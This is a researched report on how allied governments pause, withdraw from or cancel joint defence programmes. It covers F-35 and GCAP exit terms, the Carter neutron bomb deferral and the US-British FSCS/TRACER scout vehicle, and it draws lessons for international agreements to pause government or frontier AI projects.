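# Coordinated Pauses and Cancellations of Government AI Projects by Allied States

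## How allied governments share a programme and how they end one

A coordinated pause or cancellation is a shared decision by two or more allied governments to stop a project they run jointly or in parallel. Most experience with such decisions comes from weapons. Since the 1970s, NATO members and their partners have held back a nuclear warhead, dropped an armoured scout vehicle, wound down an air defence system, given up a purchase of radar aircraft and abandoned a common fighter. Sometimes the partners agreed to stop, and sometimes one of them left. Governments now also fund and order work on artificial intelligence (AI), and proposals for international limits on the most capable systems raise the same practical questions of who can stop the work and what a partner that stops first owes the others.

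Governments usually run joint weapons programmes under a memorandum of understanding (MoU), which sets out their shares, their spending limits and the terms on which they may leave.

### Why allies build together

The most obvious reason for allied governments to share a programme is to save money. According to *International Agreements* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, cooperation with allies can lower the cost of developing and producing a system and give a country access to parts and technology it lacks. It also helps armed forces operate together.

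Governments also want things from a joint programme that can conflict with saving money. In December 2023 Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom signed a treaty on a new fighter, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). In the preamble to the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), the three governments name the best ratio of cost to efficiency as a benefit of cooperation, but they also want exports, national freedom of action and a combat aircraft industry that survives in each country. A partner saves most by letting someone else build a part, but it has to build the part itself to keep its industry.

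When governments share a programme, what each one pays also depends on whether the others stay. Suppose three countries split a fixed development cost of $9 billion equally. If one leaves and pays nothing more, the other two owe $4.5 billion each instead of $3 billion. Exit terms exist largely to limit that increase.

GAO counted 303 acquisition-related arrangements that the US Army, Navy and Air Force made or amended with foreign partners in fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Together they were worth $64 billion, including the partners' contributions and contributions in kind. The number of arrangements per year fell from a peak of 73 in 2022 to 58 in 2025. Their annual value fell by 87 percent over the five years, mostly because the Air Force's arrangements shrank from $18.4 billion in 2021 to $223 million in 2025. A single project agreement can be worth billions, so the absence of a few can greatly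 reduce a year's total.

Officials gave the auditors several reasons for the decline. The military departments were short of negotiators. Approval at the top of the Pentagon typically took 3 to 15 months, against a general goal of 90 days, and at least 24 Air Force arrangements worth over $1.7 billion were still awaiting approval. The Pentagon also changed how it applied a cost-sharing rule. Until fiscal year 2023, it approved project agreements in which partners paid different but "equitable" amounts. Its lawyers then began to advise that partners must pay equal amounts unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate approved an exception, and some allies that could not afford an equal share dropped out. GAO's figures count arrangements that governments made, so they do not measure how often allies stop a programme already under way.

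### What the partners divide

Britain does not publish its memorandums of understanding, according to a guide to treaty research by the Inner Temple Library, a law library in London. The United States publishes some of its own, including at least one that Britain signed. The US Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014) reproduces a memorandum in which the defence ministries of the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia arranged to test the F-35 fighter together under realistic conditions.

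The four ministries set a cost ceiling of $550.87 million. A cost ceiling is the most that partners have agreed to spend on a programme or phase. The United States took on $449.40 million, or about 82 percent, Britain $44.97 million, the Netherlands $37.50 million and Australia $19 million. The ministries could change the ceiling or the shares only by amending the memorandum with the written consent of all four. An overrun therefore requires all four governments to decide again, and any one of them can refuse.

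Some contributions were aircraft and staff rather than cash. The Americans brought eighteen aircraft to the tests and the British and Dutch two each, while Australia sent only staff. The Americans also placed most of the contracts and supplied the director of the test team, which worked in the United States. Two American commanders and one British officer had votes on the executive committee. The Dutch and Australian delegates had no vote but had a say in approving the financial procedures and their own staff's job descriptions.

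GCAP is a more equal partnership. Each of the three governments appoints the same number of members to a steering committee, and an agency beneath it places contracts with industry on behalf of all three. The agency's top officials must come from different partner countries. The convention does not set each country's percentage of the funding or work, which the governments left to further arrangements.

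Partners rarely commit to a whole programme at once. They proceed in phases. In the development phase, they pay companies to design a system and to build and test prototypes before large-scale production. *VATGPB9510*, a British government list of joint defence projects, includes separate numbered MoUs for the Eurofighter's production and for its logistic support. The F-35 partners signed one framework for development in 2001 and another for production, which took effect in 2006. Article 2 of the GCAP convention requires the three governments to carry out the programme "on a phase-by-phase basis". Stopping is cheapest between two phases, because the old contracts have run out and nobody has signed the new ones.

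### Who decides

Armed services usually start the process because they set the requirements. In the United States, according to GAO, the military departments look for foreign partners, then draft and negotiate the arrangement. Offices under the Secretary of Defense review and approve it, and the State Department must authorise any agreement that binds the country under international law. The signatory's rank varies with the document. Ministers signed the GCAP convention, while the Pentagon's director of operational testing signed the F-35 test memorandum for the United States.

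Legislatures can also halt their country's part in a programme by withholding money, even if no minister has decided to leave. Under the F-35 memorandum, all the partners' duties are "subject to the availability of funds". A partner that runs short of funds must promptly tell the others, and if it cuts or ends its funding, the partners must consult at once about continuing in a modified form.

### Four endings, and a pause

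In a joint termination, the partners agree to end the programme together. The F-35 partners could do this at any time by written consent, after consulting on how to stop "on the most economical and equitable terms". Article 64 of the GCAP convention allows the three governments to dissolve the joint organisation if they all agree. They must then settle what happens to its contractors and other third parties, taking into account what each government has contributed. In both programmes, the partners left how to split the closing costs to negotiation.

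A phase can also expire if the partners do not decide to continue it. The F-35 test memorandum had a seven-year term, which the partners could extend in writing. The GCAP convention has no expiry date. Under Article 64, it stays in force until all the parties agree that the programme, and anything arising from it, is complete. A government that declined to join GCAP's next phase would still be a party to the convention until it withdrew or the others agreed to close the whole undertaking.

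In a unilateral withdrawal, one partner leaves while the others wish to continue. Withdrawing from one agreement can also end a country's participation in another. Any country that left the F-35 production memorandum would automatically drop out of the test memorandum 90 days after giving notice, on the same terms as if it had chosen to leave both.

In a redirection, the partners end work on the programme's main product but move its money, staff or technology to something else. The final provisions of the GCAP and F-35 texts contain no article on this, so partners who want to redirect a programme have to amend the old document or write a new one. The closest provision is the F-35 partners' duty to consult about a modified programme when one of them cuts its funding.

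A pause differs from all of these because the partners mean to resume, on a date or once some condition holds. In treaty law this is suspension, as defined in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980 is the official British text). Terminating a treaty releases the parties from any duty to perform it further (Article 70), whereas suspending it releases them only during the suspension, when they must "refrain from acts tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty (Article 72). A government that paused a treaty-based fighter programme and then scrapped the tooling would arguably have broken that rule. Keeping a pause reversible therefore costs money, because someone must keep paying for the tooling and for the engineers who know how to use it.

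The F-35 and GCAP texts have no clause on suspension, and pauses tend to be improvised. In January 2025 the Pentagon unilaterally paused certain international arrangements until it determined whether they matched the new administration's priorities. GAO reports that the pause lasted at least six months.

### The usual exit terms

A partner could leave the F-35 test programme 90 days after giving the others written notice. Leaving GCAP takes longer. Under Article 65 of its treaty, a government must first consult its partners. If it still wants to leave, it notifies the British government, the treaty's depositary, and its withdrawal takes effect 12 months later unless the partners have agreed otherwise. Under the Vienna Convention a state may revoke such a notice at any time before it takes effect, so the partners can use the notice period to bargain one last time. The right notice period depends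 on how fast the others need to react. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months for a treaty that limits AI.

A government that withdraws must keep paying during the notice period. The F-35 programme required a departing government to continue its participation, "financial or otherwise", until its withdrawal took effect. Under the GCAP convention, a departing government must fulfil all its commitments up to that date. The convention does not list these commitments but leaves the governments to define them in a separate arrangement. The governments then judge together whether the departing member has met them, which gives the two remaining members some influence over the terms of its exit.

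Termination liability is what a government owes contractors or partners because it stopped early. Companies that lose an order may have bought materials and hired people, and their contracts commonly entitle them to compensation. Under the F-35 memorandum, a partner that leaves pays any costs its exit causes from changing or ending the joint contracts, but its total contribution, including these costs, may not exceed its original share of the cost ceiling. It therefore owes the smaller of those exit costs and the part of its original share that it has not paid by the day it leaves.

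The Dutch share was $37.5 million. Under the formula, if the Netherlands had left after paying $5 million and its exit had cost $12 million, it would have owed the full $12 million and still saved $20.5 million. If it had left after paying $30 million, with the same exit cost, it would have owed only the $7.5 million left of its share and saved nothing, and the other three partners would have covered the remaining $4.5 million. A partner that leaves under this rule never pays more in total than it promised for staying, but late in a programme it may well pay the same, as the partners in the MEADS air defence system later found.

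Even the officials in charge may not know in advance what their government would owe if it withdrew. Dan Ross, a senior Canadian defence official, told a parliamentary committee that Canada had promised $550 million to the wider F-35 partnership and would have to negotiate what it still owed if it left. He could not give a figure, but said that leaving "would not be automatic or free" (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca).

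Rights to shared technology continue after a partnership ends. Each F-35 partner could keep the information it had received before withdrawing, but could use it only for F-35 purposes. The three smaller partners also needed written American consent before passing it to any other country, while the United States had no matching duty to ask them. These limits and the duty to protect secrets continued after a partner left and after the memorandum ended. Article 66 of the GCAP convention similarly keeps obligations on unpaid costs, legal claims and classified information binding after withdrawal or termination, unless all the parties decide otherwise. The convention has no article dividing the aircraft's designs among the partners, so what a departing partner could build with its knowledge depends on other documents.

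Under the two texts, partners who end a programme together must negotiate the costs, and each can veto the result. A partner can leave alone without anyone's permission, but in the F-35 case it pays the costs of its own departure up to a known limit.

### When the document has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention supplies default rules for treaties. Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty, or the parties may end it, as its text provides. The parties may also end it at any time if they all consent. If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, Article 56 lets a party withdraw only if the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The withdrawing state must give at least 12 months' notice.

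Article 62 allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change it caused by breaking its own obligations. Rising costs would seldom qualify in a weapons programme, because partners who agree on a cost ceiling have foreseen that costs may rise. A state that invokes the article must notify the other parties of its reasons and normally wait at least three months for objections.

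The Vienna rules apply to treaties. Many governments regard an MoU as a political promise that creates no rights or duties in international law, and in that case the rules do not govern it. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, describes the MoU as the most common form for a commitment of this kind. British officials use different vocabulary for the two kinds of document. In a Council of Europe drafting table, treaties have "parties" who "shall" do things, while non-binding texts have "participants" who "will".

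The British approach has not impressed American lawyers. In *International Agreements*, McNeill (1994), writing from the US Department of Defense, called the MoU a well-accepted type of legal instrument. He recorded that the United States, in an arbitration over charges at Heathrow airport, had dismissed the British approach as resting on "esoteric semantic distinctions". The F-35 memorandum follows the British style, with "participants" who "will" act, yet the State Department printed it in a series that US law treats as evidence of treaties and other international agreements. Britain may therefore have seen the memorandum as a promise while the United States saw it as an international agreement.

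International lawyers have not settled what follows when one signatory considers a text binding and the other does not. The UN's International Law Commission is drafting guidance on non-binding agreements, and in June 2026 its drafting committee proposed defining them as written agreements that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. Fife (2026), the committee's chair, reported in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the committee would leave cases of disagreement to a later commentary.

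The distinction between a treaty and a political undertaking matters less than one might expect to a government that wants to leave. In 1991 the State Department told the Senate, in a passage that McNeill quotes, that no legal rules govern withdrawal from a political undertaking and that a party may leave without legal penalty, though its partners may respond politically. But the GCAP governments, which signed a treaty, also agreed to settle disputes only by consultation, and the F-35 partners expressly ruled out courts and tribunals. Companies are in a stronger position because their contracts are binding under national law, so a government that withdraws will find it harder to resist claims from its suppliers than from its allies.

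### Terms for AI projects

A government AI project is AI development that a state runs, funds or orders, rather than development that companies do for themselves. Ministers can end a project they pay for by stopping the payments, but they need laws or other powers to halt a company that spends its own money. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. It is natural to limit because it is physical and expensive. Finke treats a ceiling on training compute as the basic form of an AI agreement, and points out that models would still improve beneath it through better data and algorithms. A compute ceiling would cap one ingredient of many products, unlike a cost ceiling in a weapons programme, which caps what the partners spend on a single product.

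Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. Partners in a joint weapons programme get much of it through working together. One agency handles GCAP's contracts, and under Article 23 of the convention each country's auditors may examine the agency's records on activities their country takes part in. Governments that develop AI separately have no shared records to examine, and a data centre that has stopped work on one model can start on another.

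## The neutron bomb, 1977 to 1981: a pause that depended on allies and on a rival

The neutron bomb, officially called an enhanced radiation weapon, is a small hydrogen bomb that kills more by radiation than by blast. An ordinary fission warhead releases about half its energy as blast and about 5 percent as immediate radiation. An enhanced radiation warhead releases 30 to 40 percent as blast and 30 to 45 percent as immediate radiation. Much of that radiation consists of neutrons, which pass through tank armour and kill the crew. *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola, 2015), a dissertation based on declassified American files, cites a 1971 estimate that a one-kiloton neutron warhead would be as militarily effective as a 15-kiloton fission warhead, which has roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

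The United States wanted the weapon because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had far more tanks in Europe than NATO. If NATO's conventional forces could not stop an invasion, its commanders might use short-range nuclear weapons, many of them on West German soil. A warhead with less blast would do less damage there. Supporters thought this made NATO's nuclear threat more believable. Opponents such as Senator Mark Hatfield replied that the reduced damage would also tempt commanders to use the weapon, and that a small nuclear war might escalate.

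In January 1976 the Ford administration told NATO's Nuclear Planning Group that it planned to fit neutron warheads to the short-range Lance missile and to 8-inch artillery shells. The group endorsed the plan, though Secretary of State Cyrus Vance later said it had merely acquiesced. Most people first heard of the weapon in June 1977, when the *Washington Post* reported that an energy agency's budget contained money for it. President Jimmy Carter, then in his fifth month in office, said he had not known the money was there.

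Deployability means whether a government can move a system to where it is needed and use it there. This can depend on whether an aircraft can lift the system, as with an armoured vehicle, but the neutron bomb's deployability depended on an ally's consent. The weapon had one purpose, to stop a tank attack in Central Europe, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown told NATO ministers in October 1977 that it had no use outside the alliance. Carter could build it without foreign approval, but to deploy it he needed an ally on the likely battlefield to accept it.

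### Who should commit first

Congress quickly approved the money for the neutron bomb, with the Senate voting 58 to 38 in July 1977 to keep it in the budget. The law Carter signed in August let him spend it once he certified that production served the national interest, unless both houses of Congress blocked him within 45 days. But Vance advised Carter that the allies would accept the weapon if pressed but would "breathe easier" if he cancelled it.

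*Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official collection of American diplomatic documents, records much of what followed. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for a telephone call in September 1977, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, asked Carter not to press the Europeans and said they would respond positively with time. Carter answered that he did not want to go ahead and then have European leaders publicly criticise him as an "international ogre".

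On 16 November Carter approved a plan from Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser. The United States would offer not to deploy the neutron bomb in Europe if the Soviet Union did not deploy the SS-20, a new missile that could carry several warheads to targets across the continent. But Carter would produce the weapon only if West Germany first agreed to host it. Stanley Resor, an American arms control negotiator, expected Soviet leaders to reject the exchange because a battlefield anti-tank weapon and a missile with the SS-20's range were not comparable. Resor and Schmidt preferred to bargain with the neutron bomb in the existing talks on conventional forces, where NATO might get a reduction in tanks in return.

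In a letter to Carter dated 5 January 1978, translated in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1978), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that both sides agree not to produce neutron weapons. If the United States went ahead, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to respond as it had when atomic weapons first appeared. He also sent letters on the subject to European governments.

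On 23 January, Schmidt complained to Walter Stoessel, the American ambassador in Bonn, that the Americans were in effect asking Europeans to decide whether to produce a nuclear weapon. Stoessel reported the conversation in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. The request was especially awkward for West Germany, which had accepted by international agreement that it would not be a nuclear power. Schmidt suggested that Carter first decide on production himself, then use the weapon to bargain with the Soviet Union. If the bargaining failed and deployment became necessary, Carter could "rely on him". Stoessel objected that production and deployment belonged together because the weapon could be used only in Europe. Schmidt replied that the United States had built other nuclear weapons before it was sure it could station them there.

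Each leader had reason to want the other to move first. If Carter produced the weapon and the Europeans then refused it, he would take the blame for something he could not use. If Schmidt invited deployment and Carter then declined to build the weapon, Schmidt would have fought critics in his own party for nothing. As early as September 1977, a West German official told the *Washington Post* that his government would not make "political fools" of itself by inviting deployment before Carter had decided on production.

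### The bargain of March 1978

By 20 March the two governments had a compromise in three steps, close to the order Schmidt had proposed. Carter would decide to produce the weapon. The United States would offer to forgo deployment in return for Soviet restraint. The allies would state that they were ready to accept the weapon in Europe if the offer failed. Schmidt would therefore not have to ask for the weapon, and Carter would have some assurance that he could deploy it.

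West Germany attached a condition, however. In notes that Viola dates to August 1978, Carter recorded Schmidt's statement that neither he nor his successors would permit deployment unless at least one other continental country also accepted the weapon. Britain had agreed to take it but did not count as continental. The likeliest candidates were reluctant, and American officials listed the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Belgium as having reservations even about production.

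Those involved disagreed about when the condition became a problem. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, recalled in 1986 that the Germans had raised it "at the last moment", and Carter remembered it in much the same way. Schmidt said at the time that his government had agreed with the Americans on everything before 20 March. Both accounts could be true if the two governments understood "agreed" differently. No second country had come forward to host the weapon, so the German promise to host it if another country did too was still of little use.

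### From cancellation to deferral

The journalist Richard Burt said in *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, an April 1978 broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that Carter decided against production in mid-March and was leaning towards cancelling the weapon altogether by the end of the month. Brzezinski wrote to Carter on 24 March to argue against giving up the weapon without a concession from the Warsaw Pact. He also warned Carter not to let the Europeans take the public blame, because making them "fall-guys" would damage the alliance.

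Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, took the news to Schmidt's home in Hamburg on 31 March and reported on the meeting in the State Department's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Schmidt, who had about 12 hours' warning, could not hide his astonishment. He said that he had worked hard to win support for the three steps, including eventual deployment on German soil, but that the decision was Carter's alone and he would accept it. Christopher asked whether a decision not to produce the weapon might still influence Soviet behaviour in a general way. Schmidt asked in reply what the Americans had got for the B-1, a bomber that Carter had cancelled the previous June without getting anything in return.

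Schmidt wanted Carter to hold off announcing the decision until NATO's council had met and the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had been to Washington. He also advised Carter to present the decision as his own and not to cite divisions among the allies. According to Burt, Schmidt then sent an urgent cable while Carter was flying home from Africa, and some of Carter's advisers used German anxiety to persuade him to reconsider. They got him to postpone production instead of cancelling it.

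Carter announced the deferral on 7 April in his *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (1978). He said he would decide later whether to add enhanced radiation features to battlefield weapons, and that the decision would be "influenced by" how much restraint the Soviet Union showed in its arms programmes and force deployments. Meanwhile, he ordered the Pentagon to continue modernising the Lance warhead and the 8-inch weapon so that neutron components could be added later.

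The statement set no date for a decision, so the allies could not tell when the pause would end. It also gave no figure for tanks or missiles. In November Carter had approved a specific exchange for the SS-20, but in April he asked for restraint in general, which left Soviet leaders unsure what would satisfy him.

### Why Carter stopped

Carter's public explanation was about the Soviet Union. Viola argues that Carter lost faith in the neutron bomb's military value because he feared that the first use of any nuclear weapon would lead quickly to a much larger exchange. Viola finds little evidence for the 1984 claim by James Schlesinger, Carter's energy secretary, that Carter had acted on moral conviction against the advice of everyone around him. In July 1977 Carter had said publicly that the neutron bomb was no more wicked than the nuclear weapons the country already had.

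Viola also rejects European resistance as the explanation, which is harder to reconcile with the documents in the dissertation. In August 1978 Carter told Brzezinski that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed to accepting it. He told Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, much the same in March 1980. If Carter had thought the weapon useless, he would have had little reason to keep offering it. His doubts about its value probably made him less willing to take the political damage alone, and without a second host country he might have had to.

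### What the allies said

Schmidt defended Carter in public. He told the West German parliament that his government had informed the Americans six months earlier that it was ready to host the weapon, according to a Reuters report in Papers Past's *Support for Carter*, and he called the deferral a signal to the Warsaw Pact to limit its own arms spending. He then telephoned Carter to report that parliament had backed both governments by a majority of fifteen, larger than his usual margin. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a friendly call. The West German press was less friendly, and *Der Spiegel* ran an article on the policies of the "unpredictable" Jimmy Carter. But Schmidt later recalled his own anger and the political damage he had suffered, in GBH's *Interview with Helmut Schmidt* (1987), made for an American television series.

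James Callaghan, the British prime minister, had less at stake. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, reports his answers to the Commons on 11 April under the title *President Carter*. Norman Tebbit, a Conservative member, suggested that Carter had undermined Callaghan, who had earlier seemed to favour deployment. Callaghan replied that the Soviet Union had already deployed far more dangerous weapons, but that the decision had always been the president's alone. He saw no reason to disagree with Carter about whether a deferral would help disarmament talks.

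### What the Soviet Union gave in return

The Soviet Union reciprocated only on the neutron bomb itself. In late April 1978 Brezhnev said that his country would hold off producing neutron weapons if the United States did too. The British defence secretary, Fred Mulley, explained in Hansard's *Enhanced Radiation Weapons* why his government, like Carter's, found this insufficient. NATO wanted the weapon to counter the Warsaw Pact's build-up of tanks. NATO had no comparable tank force, so the Warsaw Pact did not need a neutron bomb and gave up little by forgoing one. Governments that propose reciprocal pauses in AI would also have to check that both sides were giving up something they wanted.

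Brezhnev visited West Germany in early May. He and Schmidt jointly called for an end to the arms race, but their statement did not mention the neutron bomb, according to the news report *Brezhnev calls for cuts, but Bonn firm on N-bomb* (Papers Past). The United States was by then asking for cuts in Warsaw Pact forces in Central Europe. The Soviet Union continued to deploy the SS-20, and in December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan.

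### The missile decision of 1979

On 12 December 1979, two weeks before that invasion, NATO governments agreed to station new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe unless negotiations with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. The agreement followed the same basic sequence as the abandoned bargain of March 1978: a commitment, then an offer to negotiate, then deployment if the talks failed.

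Several American officials connected the two decisions. Brown concluded that the deferral had shaken European confidence in America's willingness to defend Europe. Aaron said that without the neutron bomb "fiasco" the United States would have felt less need to answer the SS-20. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), which collects American diplomats' accounts of their work, likewise holds that the episode strengthened the administration's resolve on longer-range missiles. But the deferral was not the only cause. Schmidt had raised the threat from Soviet medium-range missiles in a London lecture in 1977, so NATO would have had to deal with the SS-20 in any case, though the deferral made it harder for Carter to hesitate again.

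### Production resumes

Some work on neutron warheads continued during the pause. Viola found that between 1978 and 1980 the United States manufactured components for the warheads without assembling them. Carter told Strauss in their March 1980 meeting that the work included containers for tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen used in the warheads. By funding this work, Carter kept the pause reversible, so his successor could restart the programme quickly.

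Ronald Reagan approved production of the neutron bomb within seven months of taking office. On 10 August 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced that assembly had begun and that the finished weapons could be sent overseas within hours, according to EBSCO's *The United States Announces Production of Neutron Bombs*. Reagan's secret directive authorising production restricted storage to the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), a research group that follows nuclear weapons. The *Nuclear Weapons Databook, Volume I* lists the new 8-inch shell as in production but held in the United States, while its older counterpart was deployed in Europe.

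Reagan had separated production from deployment, as Schmidt had urged in January 1978 and Stoessel had said could not be done. He therefore needed no ally's consent to produce the warheads. But they were in the United States, across the Atlantic from the tanks they were meant to stop, and moving them in a crisis would have reopened the question of whether allies would host them.

### A failure of coordination or a useful offer?

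Critics of the deferral focused on how Carter made the decision. *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978), which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, published four weeks after the announcement, described the decision as almost improvised and argued that it cast doubt on consultation within NATO. Viola, writing much later with access to the files, also concludes that Carter's mixed feelings prevented an orderly policy and weakened the American position in the alliance.

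One defence of Carter is that he gave up little. Brown, who supported the weapon in public, told colleagues in November 1977 that it was militarily "not that important". The journalist Fred Kaplan (1978), in *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons*, wrote that it was of doubtful utility and could lead to an all-out nuclear exchange. If they were right, Carter avoided a bitter dispute in Europe without giving up much militarily, and he could still choose to produce the weapon later. He also obtained a Soviet promise not to build the same weapon, though the promise was worth little for the reason Mulley gave.

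The same argument weakens the case for seeing the deferral as a bargaining offer. If the weapon added little to NATO's defences, Soviet leaders had little military reason to make concessions in return for its deferral. The timing also counts against that reading. According to Burt, Carter had turned against production before anyone settled on a deferral, and Christopher was still asking Schmidt on 31 March whether a negative decision could be put to any diplomatic use. The condition about Soviet restraint looks more like a way to present a decision already made than the reason for it.

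The March 1978 plan was a better use of restraint, since the United States would have had a production decision to trade and the allies would have backed the offer together. It might still have failed, because Resor doubted that the Soviet Union would exchange the SS-20 for a battlefield weapon, and no second continental host had come forward. But Carter would have found out by making the offer, and Schmidt would have heard of any change of course as a partner in the plan instead of with half a day's notice.

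## The British-American scout vehicle, 1996 to 2001: cancelled over cost and deployability

In the late 1990s the United States and Britain worked together on an armoured scout vehicle that was meant to fit into an aircraft, so that it could reach a war sooner than one that had to go by sea. The US Army abandoned the project when it decided to make the rest of its force light enough to transport by air as well.

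The Americans called the programme the Future Scout and Cavalry System (FSCS), and the British called it TRACER, for Tactical Reconnaissance Armoured Combat Equipment Requirement. British scouts drove small tracked vehicles that had entered service in 1972 and performed poorly in the 1991 Gulf War. American scouts used Humvees, which had too little protection, or the M3 Bradley, an infantry carrier variant that was too tall to hide easily.

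### An equal split for unequal orders

In October 1996 the US and British armies signed a letter of intent to develop one vehicle for both. The US Army expected the partnership to save it 30 to 40 percent of the cost up to the end of engineering development. The Americans signed the memorandum of understanding in February 1998, but the British waited until July, when they had finished a defence review, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Future Scout and Cavalry System (FSCS)*.

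Britain and the United States planned a tracked vehicle with a crew of three, a 40mm gun and sensors on a mast that could rise five metres to look over a hill. It had to fit into a C-130 military transport aircraft. In January 1999 Britain, acting for both governments, gave two competing teams of British and American companies contracts worth $147 million each. Each team had 42 months, until July 2002, to design the vehicle and build a demonstrator. The governments split the cost equally, so each owed $147 million. A British minister gave Britain's share as about £90 million (Hansard, 2000).

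Some sources say Britain planned to buy 235 vehicles, but the National Audit Office's *The cost-effective delivery of an armoured vehicle capability* (2011) lists 335. The second figure is more reliable because the office, which examines government spending for Parliament, worked from the Ministry of Defence's own data. It was only a planning number, since the ministry told the House of Commons Defence Committee in an April 2001 memorandum that it had not decided how many to order. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, reproduces the memorandum.

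The US Army wanted 1,095 vehicles and Britain wanted 335, but Britain was paying half the development cost, more than three times as much per vehicle as the United States. This was still much cheaper for Britain than developing the vehicle alone. If the Americans left, Britain would have to pay for all the remaining development, and the production run would shrink from 1,430 vehicles to 335.

### The Pentagon's objections

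In January 1999, the month the contracts began, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense called for a formal review of the programme. The new vehicles would cost $3 million to $5 million each, compared with $3.6 million for the M3A3, an upgraded Bradley. Across the planned American order, the $2 million difference between the low and high figures came to about $2.2 billion.

The official also thought the Army was designing the wrong vehicle. The Army's original statement of need described a lightly armoured scout, but its detailed requirements were closer to those for a medium tank. These requirements resembled those for the M8 Armored Gun System, which the Army had already cancelled.

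The two governments responded quickly, and by March they had relaxed several requirements. The main weapon, for example, no longer had to be an automatic cannon. These changes satisfied the Pentagon. The vehicle's cost had put the programme at risk but did not end it.

### Lighter forces, and less money for scouts

In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, announced that he wanted a lighter force that could reach a crisis sooner. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisition*, the Army would first buy interim armoured vehicles for five to eight brigades. In 2008 it would begin equipping units with a new family of machines called Future Combat Systems (FCS). GAO's *Issues Facing the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* describes FCS as 18 networked systems, with vehicles that would weigh a fraction as much as existing heavy ones.

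The scout vehicle suited this vision in one respect, since it already had to fit into a C-130. But the Army needed money for the interim vehicles and for FCS, which was to include its own scout. The interim vehicle programme was worth $4 billion, according to Government Executive's *New Army vehicle clears legal hurdle* (2001). In its fiscal year 2001 budget request, the Army restructured FSCS and the Crusader artillery system and gave up seven other programmes to help pay for the change.

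The NAO gives a different reason for the American withdrawal, that the programme was unlikely to deliver the necessary vehicle in time. The British ministry's 2001 memorandum attributes it to the need for "financial headroom" for Shinseki's plans. The two explanations are compatible, because an army that wants to change quickly has less reason to fund a vehicle that is years from production. Deployability ended the programme indirectly, by changing what the Army wanted to spend its money on, and neither explanation implies that the scout was too heavy to fly.

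### Thirty-one months' notice

In December 1999 the US Army said it would leave the programme after the demonstration phase. The British therefore had 31 months' warning before the phase ended in July 2002, far more than Carter had given Schmidt.

The British still wanted the vehicle. In February 2000 Quentin Davies, a member of Parliament, asked what compensation Britain would get if the Americans withdrew. A senior procurement official replied in Hansard that neither country had committed beyond the current phase, so either could stop after it without owing anything. A partner that left during the phase would have to pay any contract costs that its departure caused, which gave the Americans a reason to finish the phase. Britain had spent about £39 million by then.

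Congress nearly forced an earlier exit. The Army had asked for $69 million to continue the demonstration in fiscal year 2001. Many legislators saw little point in paying for a vehicle that the Army no longer intended to buy, and Congress removed the money. *Procurement*, a short news item (Cole, 2000), reports that the British reacted angrily when the Senate voted for the cut and said that they expected the United States "to live up to its word". It gives the sum as $85 million rather than $69 million. An official British letter published in Hansard that June was milder, saying that both governments were pleased with progress and that Britain was following the American budget closely.

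On 14 September 2000 the Pentagon asked Congress to let it replace the money with $65.9 million that the Army had budgeted for pay but did not need. The Department of Defense's request, *Future Scout and Cavalry System* (2000), said that the United States needed the money to meet its commitments to Britain under the memorandum. Congress agreed. According to the U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001), Congress had removed the original sum "without prejudice", meaning that the cut was not a judgment of the programme's merits. The memorandum could not oblige Congress to pay, but it gave the Pentagon a strong argument for asking again.

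By April 2001 the British ministry was preparing for the Americans to leave. It told the Defence Committee that American commitment to later phases was in "considerable doubt" and that it was working on a national alternative while keeping the joint option open. It was also studying whether Britain needed a lighter family of vehicles of its own.

In September a representative of one of the companies' teams told visitors to a London arms fair that rumours of the programme's end were "grossly overdone". A month later the two governments announced that they had jointly decided to close the programme when the phase ended in July 2002.

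### How joint was the joint decision?

In December 2002 Angus Robertson, a member of Parliament, asked how much Britain had invested in TRACER before "the US partners" cancelled it. Lewis Moonie, a defence minister, replied in Hansard that the two countries had jointly agreed to end the project and that Britain had spent £131 million. The National Audit Office's account is closer to Robertson's. It found that Britain could no longer afford the project after the United States withdrew its funding in 2000, and that Britain cancelled its own work in 2001.

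Moonie was right about the form of the decision, but in substance it was closer to a unilateral withdrawal, because the Americans had ruled out the next phase almost two years earlier and had not changed their minds. The NAO's date needs some care because Congress restored the demonstration money in September 2000. By then, Britain had lost only the American funding for the engineering phase that was meant to follow.

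Think Defence doubts that money was the whole explanation. It says Britain could have continued alone but already preferred its own version of FCS, the Future Rapid Effect System (FRES). The ministry's interest in lighter vehicles in April 2001 supports this. Britain had lost its partner and was beginning to want something else, which must have made the joint announcement easier to sign.

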